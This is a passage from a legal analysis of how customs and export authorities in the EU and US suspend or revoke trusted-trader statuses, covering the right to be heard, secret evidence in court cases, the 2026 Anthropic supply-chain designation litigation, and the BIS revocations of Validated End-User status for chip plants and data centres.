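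The decision stays in force during the appeal. However, Article 45 requires customs to suspend it, wholly or partly, if there is good reason to believe that it breaks customs law or if the firm is at risk of irreparable damage. The Court of Justice confirmed that either ground is enough in *Giloy* (1997), which concerned the same wording in an earlier code.

Because either ground is enough, a European firm that can point to a clear legal error should get a stay without proving any harm. Seko, by contrast, was denied an injunction solely because it had not shown irreparable harm. But the European firm must first persuade the authority that made the decision, and few officials readily see good reason to doubt their own work. National courts can also order a stay, as the Court of Justice made clear in *Siples* (2001).

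Even so, an ordinary suspension will often end before the appeal is decided, as in CTPAT. Appeals matter more for revocations, where the alternative is a three-year wait, and for the open-ended suspensions that can follow a suspected offence.

### When a missed hearing undoes the decision

The Court of Justice has explained the right to be heard mostly in disputes about unpaid duty. In *Sopropé* (2008), Portuguese customs gave a shoe importer eight days to comment on its findings before demanding payment. The Code then in force did not provide for a hearing, but the Court held that customs must still respect the right to be heard because it is a general principle of EU law.

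Portuguese law allowed 8 to 15 days for a reply, which was acceptable in principle. The national court had to check whether the importer really had enough time, given the complexity of the case, and whether customs had left itself enough time to consider the reply. An AEO now gets 30 days, so the second question is likely to matter more. If customs suspends a firm the day after receiving 200 pages of evidence from it, a court may well doubt that customs considered the evidence.

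In *Kamino* (2014), Dutch customs decided that two logistics firms had declared garden pavilions under the wrong tariff heading, and it demanded the extra duty without hearing them first. The firms could object afterwards, but the Court held that this later hearing could make up for the missing one only if they could get the demand suspended in the meantime. In *Prequ' Italia* (2017), it added that the suspension need not be automatic, as long as a firm can ask for it and customs does not apply the conditions for granting it too strictly.

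The Court also held that a breach of the right to be heard does not by itself annul the decision. The firm must show that the outcome could have been different if customs had heard it. The Dutch firms did not dispute the tariff heading, so a hearing would not have changed the outcome and the demand could stand.

An AEO would probably find this test easier to pass. Goods either belong under a tariff heading or they do not, but customs must judge whether an infringement is "serious" or a new fence is good enough. A firm with almost any relevant evidence can therefore argue that the evidence might have changed the official's mind. For instance, a firm that lost its status because of a director's tax offence might have shown that he had left the company two years earlier. A firm that admits it is insolvent would have much less to argue.

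Without the test, a firm that everyone agrees should not have trusted status would get it back until customs had written a letter, waited 30 days and taken it away again. This is the defence against the criticism that the test excuses customs for ignoring the rules in a hopeless case.

### Uneven practice and the new customs code

All of this depends on 27 national authorities applying the same rules in the same way. The European Court of Auditors subtitled its 2023 report on AEOs *Solid customs programme with untapped potential and uneven implementation*. Public figures on suspensions and revocations across the EU are scarce, so it is hard to tell whether a firm in one country is more likely to lose its status than a similar firm in another. Europe has no public equivalent of GAO's count of CBP's decisions, even though CBP's records were poor.

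The EU has now agreed a new customs code meant to address the problem. In the preamble to the Council of the European Union's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2026), the member states' governments acknowledge "divergent national practices" and difficulties in monitoring AEOs, and refer to the auditors' findings. Customs will have to examine each AEO in depth at least every three years, including a visit to its premises. National authorities must also report their decisions and monitoring to a new EU Customs Authority in Lille, which should make it possible to compare countries.

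The Council adopted that position on 3 September, according to the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3931/26* (2026). Parliament's final approval on 16 September completed the legislative procedure, Eunews (2026) reported. The regulation takes effect the day after it is published in the EU's Official Journal, but most of its provisions apply only 12 months later, according to Mondaq's *The EU’s Largest Customs Overhaul in Decades is Almost Final* (2026). A firm that receives a warning letter this autumn therefore still has its rights under the 2013 Code.

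The new text keeps most of the present system for AEOs. The grounds for suspension move from the Delegated Regulation into the code, while the rules on appeals and stays hardly change. The Commission still has to set the length of the reply period in further legislation, so the current 30 days may change.

The right to be heard could be weakened by a new exception that will let customs skip the hearing when there is a threat to the financial interests of the Union or a member state. Many customs offences involve some unpaid duty, so an authority that wants to act quickly could try to fit a large share of its cases into this exception. The nature or level of the threat must still require skipping the hearing, and courts will presumably have to decide how large a loss meets that test.

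### Trust and Check traders

The new code also creates a higher grade of trusted firm, the "Trust and Check" trader. These traders give customs access to their electronic records, as close to real time as possible. In return, they may be allowed to release goods on behalf of customs and pay duty later. Customs will examine each of them in depth at least every two years.

The Council of the European Union text adds several grounds for suspending this status. Customs may suspend the status while it reassesses a firm after a significant change, such as a new owner, or after the firm moves to another member state. It must suspend the status if the firm is involved in fraud in its business, or if it learns that the firm has infringed other legislation that customs enforces, such as product safety rules.

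That last ground is surprisingly broad. A firm must have no serious or repeated infringements to obtain the status, but a single infringement of any size seems enough to suspend it. Read literally, the rule would suspend the status of an importer of a million toys a year over one wrongly labelled box. Customs authorities are unlikely to read it that way, and the Commission may add a threshold when it writes the detailed rules. For now, the best-documented firms face the strictest rule, and customs authorities will find mistakes at these firms that they would never notice at others, because they can see into these firms' systems.

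The EU Customs Authority will also be able to investigate signs that a Trust and Check trader does not comply, and to recommend that the national authority suspend or revoke the trader's status. If the national authority does too little, the Commission will be able to require it to act by a set date. These powers are meant to stop a firm from settling in the most lenient country to gain easier access to the whole EU market.

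But it is unclear when the firm can respond. When the Commission wants a member state to revoke a binding tariff ruling, the new code requires the Commission to give the firm its grounds and hear the firm first. The article on Trust and Check traders has no such requirement. The national authority would normally have to hear the firm, but by then it would have an instruction to carry out, and the firm's answer could hardly change the result. Under *Sopropé* the Commission should hear the firm anyway, because the right to be heard applies even where the legislation omits it, but it would have been simpler to include the requirement from the tariff rules.

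According to Eunews, companies that repeatedly break the rules will also risk losing their AEO or Trust and Check status and being fined 1 to 6 per cent of the value of their imports over the previous 12 months. Mondaq describes these penalties as aimed at e-commerce operators.

The new code will make AEO status much more important for some firms. Today an importer that loses it can keep importing, with more checks and fewer simplifications. Under the new rules, a customs representative, a firm that deals with customs on behalf of others, will need to be an AEOC or a Trust and Check trader to clear goods sold online from outside the EU or to offer its services in another member state. A representative that depends on online parcels would have to stop clearing them on the day its suspension took effect, and its clients would have to find another firm.

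## Secret evidence: what American courts let an agency withhold

A firm can answer only the facts it knows about, yet security agencies often act on intelligence reports, tip-offs or another company's records that they refuse to disclose. Seko eventually got the facts behind its suspension, so no court had to decide whether CBP could have withheld them. Three appeals-court rulings, involving two foreign pilots, a buyer of wind-farm projects and a pencil importer, deal more directly with that question. None of these parties had trusted status in the sense used here, but the pilots' case was against TSA and the importer's was against CBP, so much of the reasoning also applies to air cargo firms and CTPAT members.

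### TSA's procedure for pilots

If TSA decides that a pilot is a security threat, it notifies the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which issues pilots' certificates. The FAA then has to act on the notification without judging for itself whether TSA is right. Two sections of the Code of Federal Regulations govern TSA's side of the procedure, 1540.115 for US citizens and 1540.117 for everyone else:

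1. TSA's head of intelligence sends the pilot an initial notification. It has to contain only two statements, that this official has personally reviewed the material and that the pilot poses a threat. The FAA suspends the certificate.
2. The pilot has 15 days to ask for the "releasable materials" behind the notification.
3. TSA has 30 days to respond, or longer if it finds good cause.
4. The pilot has 15 days to reply in writing.
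5. A more senior official reviews the file and makes a final decision within 30 days, which TSA can also extend. For a foreign pilot, TSA's deputy head decides. For a citizen, the deputy and then the head of TSA must both conclude that the pilot is a threat.
6. The FAA revokes the certificate, or TSA withdraws its notification.

Without extensions, this takes about 90 days, during which the pilot cannot use the certificate. The threshold is low, because a pilot "suspected of posing" a threat counts as a threat. TSA never discloses classified information under these sections, and it reserves the right to withhold anything else "not warranting disclosure". On its face, that phrase would let TSA withhold an ordinary business document.

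The same part of the regulations gives more protection to people who work with air cargo, including the owners and directors of freight forwarders, than to pilots. TSA must tell them the basis for its finding and give them 60 days to appeal, and it revokes their clearance immediately only if they may pose an imminent threat. Timing may explain much of the difference, since TSA wrote the pilots' rules in January 2003, 16 months after the September 11 attacks, and the cargo workers' rules in 2009.

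### Jifry: two pilots and a classified file

TSA and the FAA introduced the pilots' rules during a dispute, shortly before they would have had to explain themselves. Judge Rogers (2004) recounts the dispute in *Tarek H. Jifry and Maan H. Zarie v. Federal Aviation Administration*. Jifry and Zarie were Saudi citizens who used their American pilot certificates to fly outside the United States. In August 2002 TSA wrote to the FAA that they were a security risk, "[b]ased upon information available to us", and the FAA revoked their certificates.

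The pilots appealed to the National Transportation Safety Board. On 17 January 2003 an administrative law judge ordered the two agencies to list the documents they were withholding, and key witnesses to be deposed by mid-February. A week later the FAA dropped the revocations. That day the agencies published the new rules without public comment, and TSA used them to issue both pilots new notifications.

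Under the new rules, the Board considered only whether TSA had properly told the pilots in writing that they were a threat. TSA had, so the pilots lost. TSA had sent them the materials it could release, but these left out the facts behind its finding, which were classified. The pilots replied that they were not threats and that they could not rebut evidence they had never seen.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the revocations in June 2004. The judges read the classified reports without the pilots or their lawyers present and found the basis for TSA's conclusion "obvious". Judge Rogers did not decide whether foreign citizens living abroad had any right to due process, because she thought the two pilots had already received all the process such a right could require.

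Rogers applied the three *Mathews* factors and gave the pilots' interest in flying foreign aircraft abroad very little weight beside the government's interest in keeping terrorists out of cockpits. The pilots had been able to reply in writing, a senior official had reviewed the file afresh, and judges had read the secret part. Rogers followed the court's earlier cases on foreign groups that the State Department had listed as terrorist organisations, which held that the groups were entitled only to notice, the unclassified part of the record and a chance to answer in writing.

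She said almost nothing about the remaining factor, the risk of a mistake. TSA's deputy head had told the court he chose to "err on the side of caution", a policy that will catch some innocent pilots. An undated news item, AVweb's *…But Whos Next?*, counted 13 foreign pilots who had lost American certificates on security grounds since the attacks. Seven appealed, and three got their certificates back after a review. The numbers are tiny, but three successes in seven appeals suggest mistakes were not rare. Judges reading a file alone can tell whether a report supports a suspicion, but will find it much harder to tell whether the report is about the right man.

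The pilots also asked for "sensitive security information", unclassified material that TSA restricts. Rogers refused because TSA's rules gave access only to representatives of people whom TSA already required to protect such information, and the pilots were not under that requirement. A freight forwarder is, because its own security programme is restricted material. TSA has since rewritten its access rules, but a forwarder that needs some of this information to contest a withdrawal should still have a stronger claim than the pilots had.

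TSA has changed neither section since the ruling. The one for foreign pilots still has its January 2003 wording, and TSA last amended the one for citizens in August 2003. Congress made the important change in December 2003, six months before Rogers wrote. According to the Federal Register's *Ineligibility for an Airman Certificate Based on Security Grounds* (2005), the new law gave US citizens who hold certificates administrative and judicial review. They can have a hearing before an administrative law judge, and the law allows for an unclassified summary of the secret evidence. Foreign pilots kept only the procedure TSA had already given them.

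### Ralls: the unclassified part of the record

Ralls was an American company with two Chinese owners. In March 2012 it bought four small companies that planned to build wind farms in Oregon, at sites in or near airspace the US Navy used for training. It completed the purchase before notifying the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies that reviews foreign acquisitions for security risks. CFIUS ordered construction to stop that summer, and in September President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the companies.

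Ralls had answered the committee's questions and given a presentation, but nobody had told it which facts worried the government. It could defend its project only in general terms because it didn't know whether the government objected to the height of the turbines, the nationality of the engineers or something else. If Ralls had known, it might have offered to move a turbine or hire different engineers.

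In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the company in an opinion by Judge Karen Henderson. The law on foreign acquisitions barred courts from reviewing the President's decision to block a purchase, but Henderson held that they could still review the procedure that led to it. She found that Ralls had a protected interest because it owned the four companies under state law. The government argued that Ralls had accepted the risk of losing them by buying before it asked for review. Henderson answered that the purchase was complete and that the possibility of a later review did not change Ralls's ownership.

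Due process entitled Ralls to notice, to the unclassified evidence behind the decision and to a chance to rebut that evidence, but not to anything classified. This was a limited victory, because the President could have read the company's better-informed reply and still ordered the same sale. Ralls and the government settled in 2015, so the case never showed how much difference the evidence would have made.

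### Royal Brush: another company's secrets

Royal Brush, an American importer, bought pencils from a company in the Philippines. In February 2018 the pencil maker Dixon Ticonderoga told CBP that the pencils were Chinese and that Royal Brush was avoiding antidumping duties, which are extra charges on goods that foreign producers sell at unfairly low prices. In *Royal Brush Manufacturing, Inc. v. United States*, Judge Barnett (2020) wrote that a CBP officer visited the Philippine site unannounced and saw dust and cobwebs on the machines and staff repacking Chinese goods into boxes labelled "Made in Philippines".

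A CBP team returned for four days in November. It concluded, partly from payroll records, that the site could not have produced nearly as many pencils as it had exported. CBP told Royal Brush this conclusion but withheld the numbers behind it and photographs of the site, because they were confidential business information.

The numbers could have mattered. Suppose CBP assumed that each of 20 workers could finish 1,000 pencils a day, when the machines let each finish 10,000. The site's true capacity would be 200,000 pencils a day instead of CBP's 20,000. An importer that saw the figures could spot the mistake in minutes, but one told only that capacity was "too low" could do little more than deny it.

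CBP then mishandled Royal Brush's rebuttal. On 6 March 2019 it invited the company to respond to the team's report because the report contained new information. On 19 March it rejected the response, partly because the response contained new facts. Two days later it said that the report had contained no new information and that Royal Brush had therefore never been entitled to respond.

Judge Barnett of the Court of International Trade sent the case back to CBP to reconsider the redactions and the rebuttal. CBP supplied summaries of what it had withheld and stood by its finding, and the court eventually accepted this. Royal Brush appealed to the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from that court, and won in 2023. *CAFC*, a post on a customs-law blog, sets out the reasoning.

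The government relied on the Trade Secrets Act, which forbids officials from disclosing business secrets except as "authorized by law". In ordinary antidumping cases, the law provides for protective orders, which let lawyers read confidential evidence if they promise not to pass it on. No such law covered this type of investigation, so CBP argued that it was not allowed to disclose the confidential evidence.

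The Federal Circuit replied that the Constitution itself provided the authorisation. When an agency's finding about a particular party seriously injures that party, due process includes the right to know the evidence, even if it is confidential business information. The court called this a "relatively immutable principle", wording that goes back to *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). In that case an engineer lost his security clearance, and therefore his job, on the word of informants he could not question. The Supreme Court decided in his favour without settling the constitutional question. The Federal Circuit added that CBP had inherent power to create its own protective orders, which CBP did by regulation the following year.

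Royal Brush also overcame a mootness argument like the one the government used against Seko. CBP had already charged duties on two shipments, and Royal Brush had not used the separate procedure for protesting them, so the government said there was nothing left to decide. The court disagreed because CBP could still use the evasion finding to seek a penalty. A CTPAT member whose suspension has ended might similarly argue that the suspension still counts against its record.

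### Why the pilots lost and the companies won

| | *Jifry* (2004) | *Ralls* (2014) | *Royal Brush* (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Two Saudi pilots living abroad | American company with Chinese owners | American importer |
| Interest at stake | Certificates to fly; the court left open whether the pilots had constitutional rights | Ownership of four companies | Duties, and a possible penalty |
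| Material withheld | Classified intelligence | All the evidence, classified or not | Confidential business information |
| What due process required | Nothing more than the pilots had received | The unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it | The evidence CBP relied on, if necessary under a protective order |

The pilots' nationality played a limited part in the ruling. Rogers assumed for the sake of argument that they had constitutional rights and still ruled against them. Their nationality did make their interest seem weaker, because they flew foreign aircraft outside the United States. An American pilot with a family to support would have a stronger interest, but would probably not have seen the intelligence reports either.

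But a claimant needs a protected interest to invoke due process. Ralls owned companies, and a duty bill takes an importer's money, which is property by any definition. A CTPAT member has a weaker claim than either of them or a freight forwarder, so CBP could accept everything the Federal Circuit said about evidence and still argue that due process does not apply.

Once a claimant has a protected interest, whether the material is classified seems to matter most. This helps reconcile *Jifry* and *Ralls*, which had different results. In both cases, the court required the agency to hand over only the unclassified part of its file. Ralls had received none of that part, while the pilots had received theirs, which contained no facts.

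There is sound reason to treat intelligence differently from business records, because a leak that names an informant may get that person killed, while one that reveals a factory's output may lose its owner some sales. Courts also have long experience of using protective orders for commercial secrets, whereas a lawyer needs a security clearance to read classified reports.

Even so, classification is a crude test of what an agency may withhold, because the government decides what to classify. An agency that expects a lawsuit has a reason to rest its decision on the classified part of its file. Rogers thought the court could check whether TSA had classified its material properly, but judges will seldom feel able to tell an intelligence agency that a document is harmless. An unclassified summary would often be a better compromise. For example, "Someone who shared your address in 2001 was later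 arrested" gives a pilot something to answer without revealing how TSA found out.

Much of what CBP holds on a CTPAT member is seizure reports, seal numbers and other firms' shipping data, which is probably closer to the pencil importer's file than to the pilots'. The Federal Circuit's rulings bind the Court of International Trade, where Seko sued, so CBP could not defend a vague suspension letter there just by saying that the details belonged to another company. *CAFC* suggests that the ruling in the pencil case may also help importers accused of using forced labour, who make the same complaint about hidden evidence. None of the three cases settles what happens when CBP wants to protect a confidential informant in a drug investigation, whose identity is neither classified intelligence nor a trade secret.

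### The Anthropic designation

The newest litigation is mainly about when an agency must give a firm its reasons. In 2026 the Department of War, as the US defence department now calls itself, excluded the AI developer Anthropic from its supply chain. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the department but would not let it use Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on "all lawful use", according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

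On 3 March Secretary Pete Hegseth determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Before acting, the government must ordinarily notify the supplier, give its reasons as far as national security allows, and wait up to 30 days for a response. An official who finds an urgent national security interest may act first and complete these steps afterwards, and Hegseth made that finding. Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March, and the exclusion took effect immediately, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

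On 8 April the D.C. Circuit denied Anthropic's request for a stay. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the department obtains AI during a war. This resembles the balancing in *Jifry*, although this time the claimant was American and alleged losses that could run into billions of dollars.

Anthropic lost *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) in the D.C. Circuit by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas rejected its due-process claim because the department had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it and had let the company contest the decision, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026)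 reports that the majority found the department had not followed the Act's mandatory steps but treated this as harmless error. The majority reasoned that earlier process "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision, according to Anthropic's request for a rehearing, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

This reasoning has some merit. Anthropic and the department had been arguing over the same contract terms for months, so Anthropic knew the department's position and had already answered it. Sending the decision back for another exchange of letters might have changed nothing. The Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned similarly about the Dutch importers of garden pavilions.

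But Anthropic had been negotiating a contract, and the Act requires findings on different questions. Hegseth had to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and a supplier is often the best source of ideas for one. Anthropic could also have explained what control, if any, it had over a model once the department was running it. The department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its own systems, so it could perhaps have used 30 of them to hear from the company first. Its later review took much longer than that, as Anthropic told the court only on 4 June that it had received the department's decision on reconsideration.

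The harmless-error ruling could weaken *Ralls* in practice. A firm that knows the reasons in advance has some chance of changing an official's mind, but if it sues afterwards instead, it has to overcome the government's assurance that nothing would have changed the decision. Henderson, who wrote *Ralls*, dissented in Anthropic's case, mainly because she thought the majority had read the Act too broadly. In her view, Congress was concerned with threats such as foreign sabotage, not with an American company that openly builds restrictions into its product.

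A federal trial court in California reached the opposite result on largely the same facts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it the process the Fifth Amendment required beforehand. Her case concerned a designation under a different statute, along with wider federal restrictions, so the two courts could disagree about notice without either overruling the other. Lin's permanent injunction blocks the designation she reviewed, but the one under the 2018 Act remains in force, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026).

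Anthropic asked for a rehearing, by the panel or the full D.C. Circuit, on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not ruled by 20 November. Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Until it does, the September decision is precedent in the D.C. Circuit. A freight forwarder that loses its approval in an emergency withdrawal can challenge TSA there or in the appeals court for its home region, and for now it would probably have a better chance in its home region.

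## Withdrawal without a lapse: the 2025 Validated End-User revocations

In August 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports of sensitive technology, revoked the Validated End-User (VEU) status of chip plants in China. Suppliers can ship listed controlled goods to a site with this status without first getting a licence. BIS did not accuse any of the plants of wrongdoing, whereas the Department of War had to make a finding about Anthropic before it excluded the company.

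The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the programme in 2007. An applicant chooses which sites to put forward and must agree in writing to periodic visits by American officials, according to BIS's *Validated End User Program FAQs*. A site in China may use the goods only for civil purposes.

### How the chip plants lost their status

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China. BIS gave Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean companies with plants there, a waiver so that suppliers could continue to equip those plants. A year later it extended this treatment through the VEU programme and said it had worked closely with the South Korean government to avoid harmful disruption to chip supplies, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Says VEU Program Is Loophole, Plans to Delist Samsung, SK Hynix* (2025).

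On 29 August 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reversed that policy. Its press release, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), called the arrangement a "Biden-era loophole" and noted that no American-owned chip plant in China had the same privilege. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, said the administration wanted to close loopholes that put American companies at a competitive disadvantage.

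"Loophole" is a strange word for an exemption that BIS wrote deliberately. The programme was 16 years old when the Biden administration expanded it, and Samsung and SK Hynix already had the status by then, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) described the change as an update to their lists of eligible goods. BIS could have undone the expansion by shortening those lists, but it removed the plants altogether. In 2025 it left alone Chinese subsidiaries of the American companies AMD and Applied Materials, which were also on the list of holders in the Federal Register (2024).

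The Bureau of Industry and Security's notice, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), named Samsung China Semiconductor, SK hynix Semiconductor (China) and Intel Semiconductor (Dalian). SK hynix had bought the Dalian plant from Intel earlier that year. The notice did not mention the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, but TSMC announced that its Nanjing plant would lose validated end-user status on the same date, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*.

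In the notice, BIS wrote only that its review committee had "determined to remove" the three companies. It gave its reasons in the press release, which has no legal force. European customs authorities must state their reasons in the decision itself.

### The 120 days and what came after

BIS published the notice on 2 September 2025 and made it effective 120 days later, on 31 December. Until then suppliers could ship without a licence as before. The notice contains no exception for goods that a plant had already ordered, so a pump already on order needed a licence if it left the United States on 5 January.

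BIS told the companies to use the 120 days to "apply for and obtain" licences, but they could not control how quickly BIS answered. A plant whose suppliers applied in September could still have had no licence on 31 December if BIS was slow, and the notice did not provide for an extension in that case.

BIS estimated that the change would produce 1,000 extra licence applications a year. At 29.7 minutes each, they would take 495 hours, which is trivial for companies of this size. But the estimate covers only the time spent on the forms, and a plant that needs a spare part loses far more from waiting for a decision.

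BIS also announced in advance that it intended to approve licences that let the companies operate their existing plants and to refuse any for expanding capacity or upgrading technology. The companies therefore learned much more about their future than Seko did from CBP's first letters. The line between operating and upgrading isn't always clear, though. Replacing a worn-out ten-year-old machine is arguably both if its maker now sells only a better model.

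Press reports at the turn of the year said that BIS had granted Samsung and SK Hynix annual licences for 2026, and TSMC said that its Nanjing plant had received one too. The terms are hard to check because BIS keeps information about licence applications confidential unless a senior Commerce official approves its release. The public can no longer look up which goods a plant may receive, as it could under the old status.

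An annual licence keeps a plant running, but it also makes it easier for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to withdraw permission later. BIS can decline to grant another licence, just as TSA could drop a forwarder at its annual renewal before 2024. BIS can also revise, suspend or revoke a licence during the year, a power it clarified in its *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations* (2011).

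### What section 748.15 guarantees

Section 748.15 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *Part 748*, governs the programme. Its one sentence on withdrawal makes the authorisation "subject to revision, suspension, or revocation entirely or in part". The section sets no grounds, notice period, hearing or appeal, so BIS chose the 120 days itself.

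The End-User Review Committee, made up of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and other agencies where appropriate, decides whether to grant or remove validated end-user status. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, it must vote unanimously to grant the status but can remove it by a majority. If only the four named departments vote, any one of them can block a firm's approval, and removing an approved firm takes three votes.

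This protects a firm a little, because a single hostile official could end the status if every department had to go on agreeing. But while a department that loses the vote can take the matter to a more senior interagency committee, the firm has no such right. When the government wants to nominate a firm for the status, it must tell the firm before the committee decides, but the procedures include no similar duty when the committee is considering removing one.

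A firm can't use the Administrative Procedure Act to fill these gaps, because section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from most of it. BIS relied on this section in 2025 to skip a proposed rule, public comments and any delay before the rule took effect. The exemption also removes the requirement of written notice and a chance to comply, which Seko invoked against CBP, and the provisions that normally let a court set aside an arbitrary decision.

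Courts can still review some claims. In *Dart v. United States* (1988), decided under an earlier export law that also restricted review, the D.C. Circuit held that it could hear a claim that the Commerce Secretary had exceeded his statutory powers. A firm can also bring a constitutional claim, but a VEU would probably lose. A status that BIS may revoke on any ground resembles the untenured job in *Roth*, and the plants are foreign companies operating abroad, whose right to due process *Jifry* left open. A freight forwarder, by comparison, can ask a court of appeals to review whether the evidence supports TSA's decision.

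### No fault to correct

The usual steps of reply, repair and reinstatement would not have helped Samsung. BIS had made no allegation for it to refute, and a new fence or staff training would not have changed the fact that a South Korean company owned a chip plant in China.

Since *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), American courts have generally held that the Constitution requires a hearing for decisions that depend on facts about a few particular people, but not for general policies that affect many. The VEU revocations fall between the two. BIS published them as a rule and justified them with a policy on all foreign-owned chip plants, but the rule names only three companies.

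In *Mathews* terms, a hearing would have prevented few mistakes because nobody disputed the facts. It could still have improved the decision, because the companies had the kind of information an agency needs to set a fair transition period: which machines were due for replacement, how long their suppliers took to prepare an application and which parts would stop a production line if they arrived late. BIS may well have heard this in private, since it had consulted the South Korean government in 2023, but no rule required it to ask.

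The four months' notice that BIS gave the plants makes up for some of this, since TSA gives a forwarder no time to wind down. BIS could wait because it was concerned about what the plants might become over several years. Unlike a smuggler, who can do serious harm in four months, a chip plant with civil customers would mostly keep making chips during that time.

This notice also gave the companies a strong incentive to bring forward their orders, because for 120 days they could still receive licence-free equipment that BIS intended to restrict. The government presumably accepted this risk to avoid shutting down plants that supply much of the world with memory chips. If it had feared a sudden advance in the plants' technology, it could have stopped new types of equipment at once and allowed spare parts for the full period, since section 748.15 permits partial revocation.

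A withdrawal based on policy does less damage to a firm's reputation, because customers have no reason to think that the firm cheated. But the firm has no way to earn the status back. A suspended CTPAT member can work towards reinstatement, whereas Samsung has to wait for the government to change its policy. Governments do change export policy, and only two weeks after the revocations took effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some exports of AI chips to China to case-by-case review.

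### The version for data centres

BIS had meanwhile created a second kind of VEU that is much closer to a verified compute customer. From October 2024, a data centre abroad could apply to receive advanced AI chips without a licence for each shipment. The scheme covered countries where such chips needed a licence, except those under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS expected about ten applications.

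An applicant had to list its current and potential customers, submit its security plans, and state how much computing power each type of use required. Its government had to give the United States assurances about how the technology would be used. BIS could attach conditions to the approval, such as a ban on supplying computing power above a set limit to countries of concern.

After approval, the data centre had to report to BIS twice a year and allow on-site inspections. Under the 2024 rule, its reports covered the chips it held, when they had arrived, who its customers were and how those customers were using the chips. A CTPAT member describes its own security to CBP but doesn't have to submit a customer list every six months.

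In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan to license advanced chips worldwide, which split the data-centre status in two. A Universal VEU, with headquarters in the United States or a close ally, could build in many countries under one approval, but could put no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the allied group and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. A National VEU needed a separate approval for each country.

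BIS also capped the computing power a National VEU could install. The cap, measured in total processing performance (TPP), was 633 million TPP for early 2025 and was set to rise to about 5 billion in 2027. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that 12 million TPP equals roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. By that estimate, the cap would have risen from about 40,000 chips to more than 300,000, enough for a very large data centre.

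The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* added grounds for withdrawal to the single sentence in section 748.15:

- BIS could revoke the status if a data centre did not cooperate with its monitoring and audits.
- It could revoke the status, in one country or everywhere, if the holder broke any of the security or other requirements.
- It could revoke a National VEU's status if either government ended the agreement between the two countries.

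Under the second ground, BIS could refuse a holder further chips or licences instead of revoking its status. The third ground had nothing to do with the data centre's conduct, so an operator with a perfect record could have lost its status over a diplomatic dispute. The chip plants faced the same kind of risk, but a data centre would have read about it before applying.

Holders also had to tell BIS whenever they failed to meet a requirement. BIS did not promise leniency to holders that reported their own failures, although the Department of Homeland Security had promised it to CTPAT members in 2013. The security standards contained hundreds of detailed controls, so nearly every holder would have had a failure to report, and an honest holder would have given BIS grounds for revocation within months. BIS could hardly have revoked the status every time, but holders would have depended entirely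 on its discretion.

The guidelines also did not specify what would happen to chips a data centre had already installed. Revocation would have stopped new licence-free shipments, but neither the guidelines nor section 748.15 required the operator to switch off or return the chips it had. A revoked data centre might therefore have kept most of its computing power for years while the chips slowly became obsolete.

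### An approval that BIS abolished

The two data-centre statuses had barely come into operation when BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and planned to rescind it, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reported. BIS left the text in the regulations, and eCFR's *Part 748* still listed the data-centre guidelines in July 2026. A firm checking the law in that period would have found a full application procedure for a scheme BIS had abandoned. It was unclear whether the firm could have applied under the simpler 2024 version instead.

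BIS removed the data-centre VEU in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It is unclear whether any data centre ever held the status. BIS does not seem to have announced a recipient, and a missing entry in the public list would not prove that there was none, because a data centre could use its approval letter as proof before BIS updated the list.

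Under the November rule, an exporter needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another embargoed country. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator also needs BIS's permission to start serving such a customer above that limit with chips it has already installed. A data centre can therefore lose its licence-free position by signing a contract.

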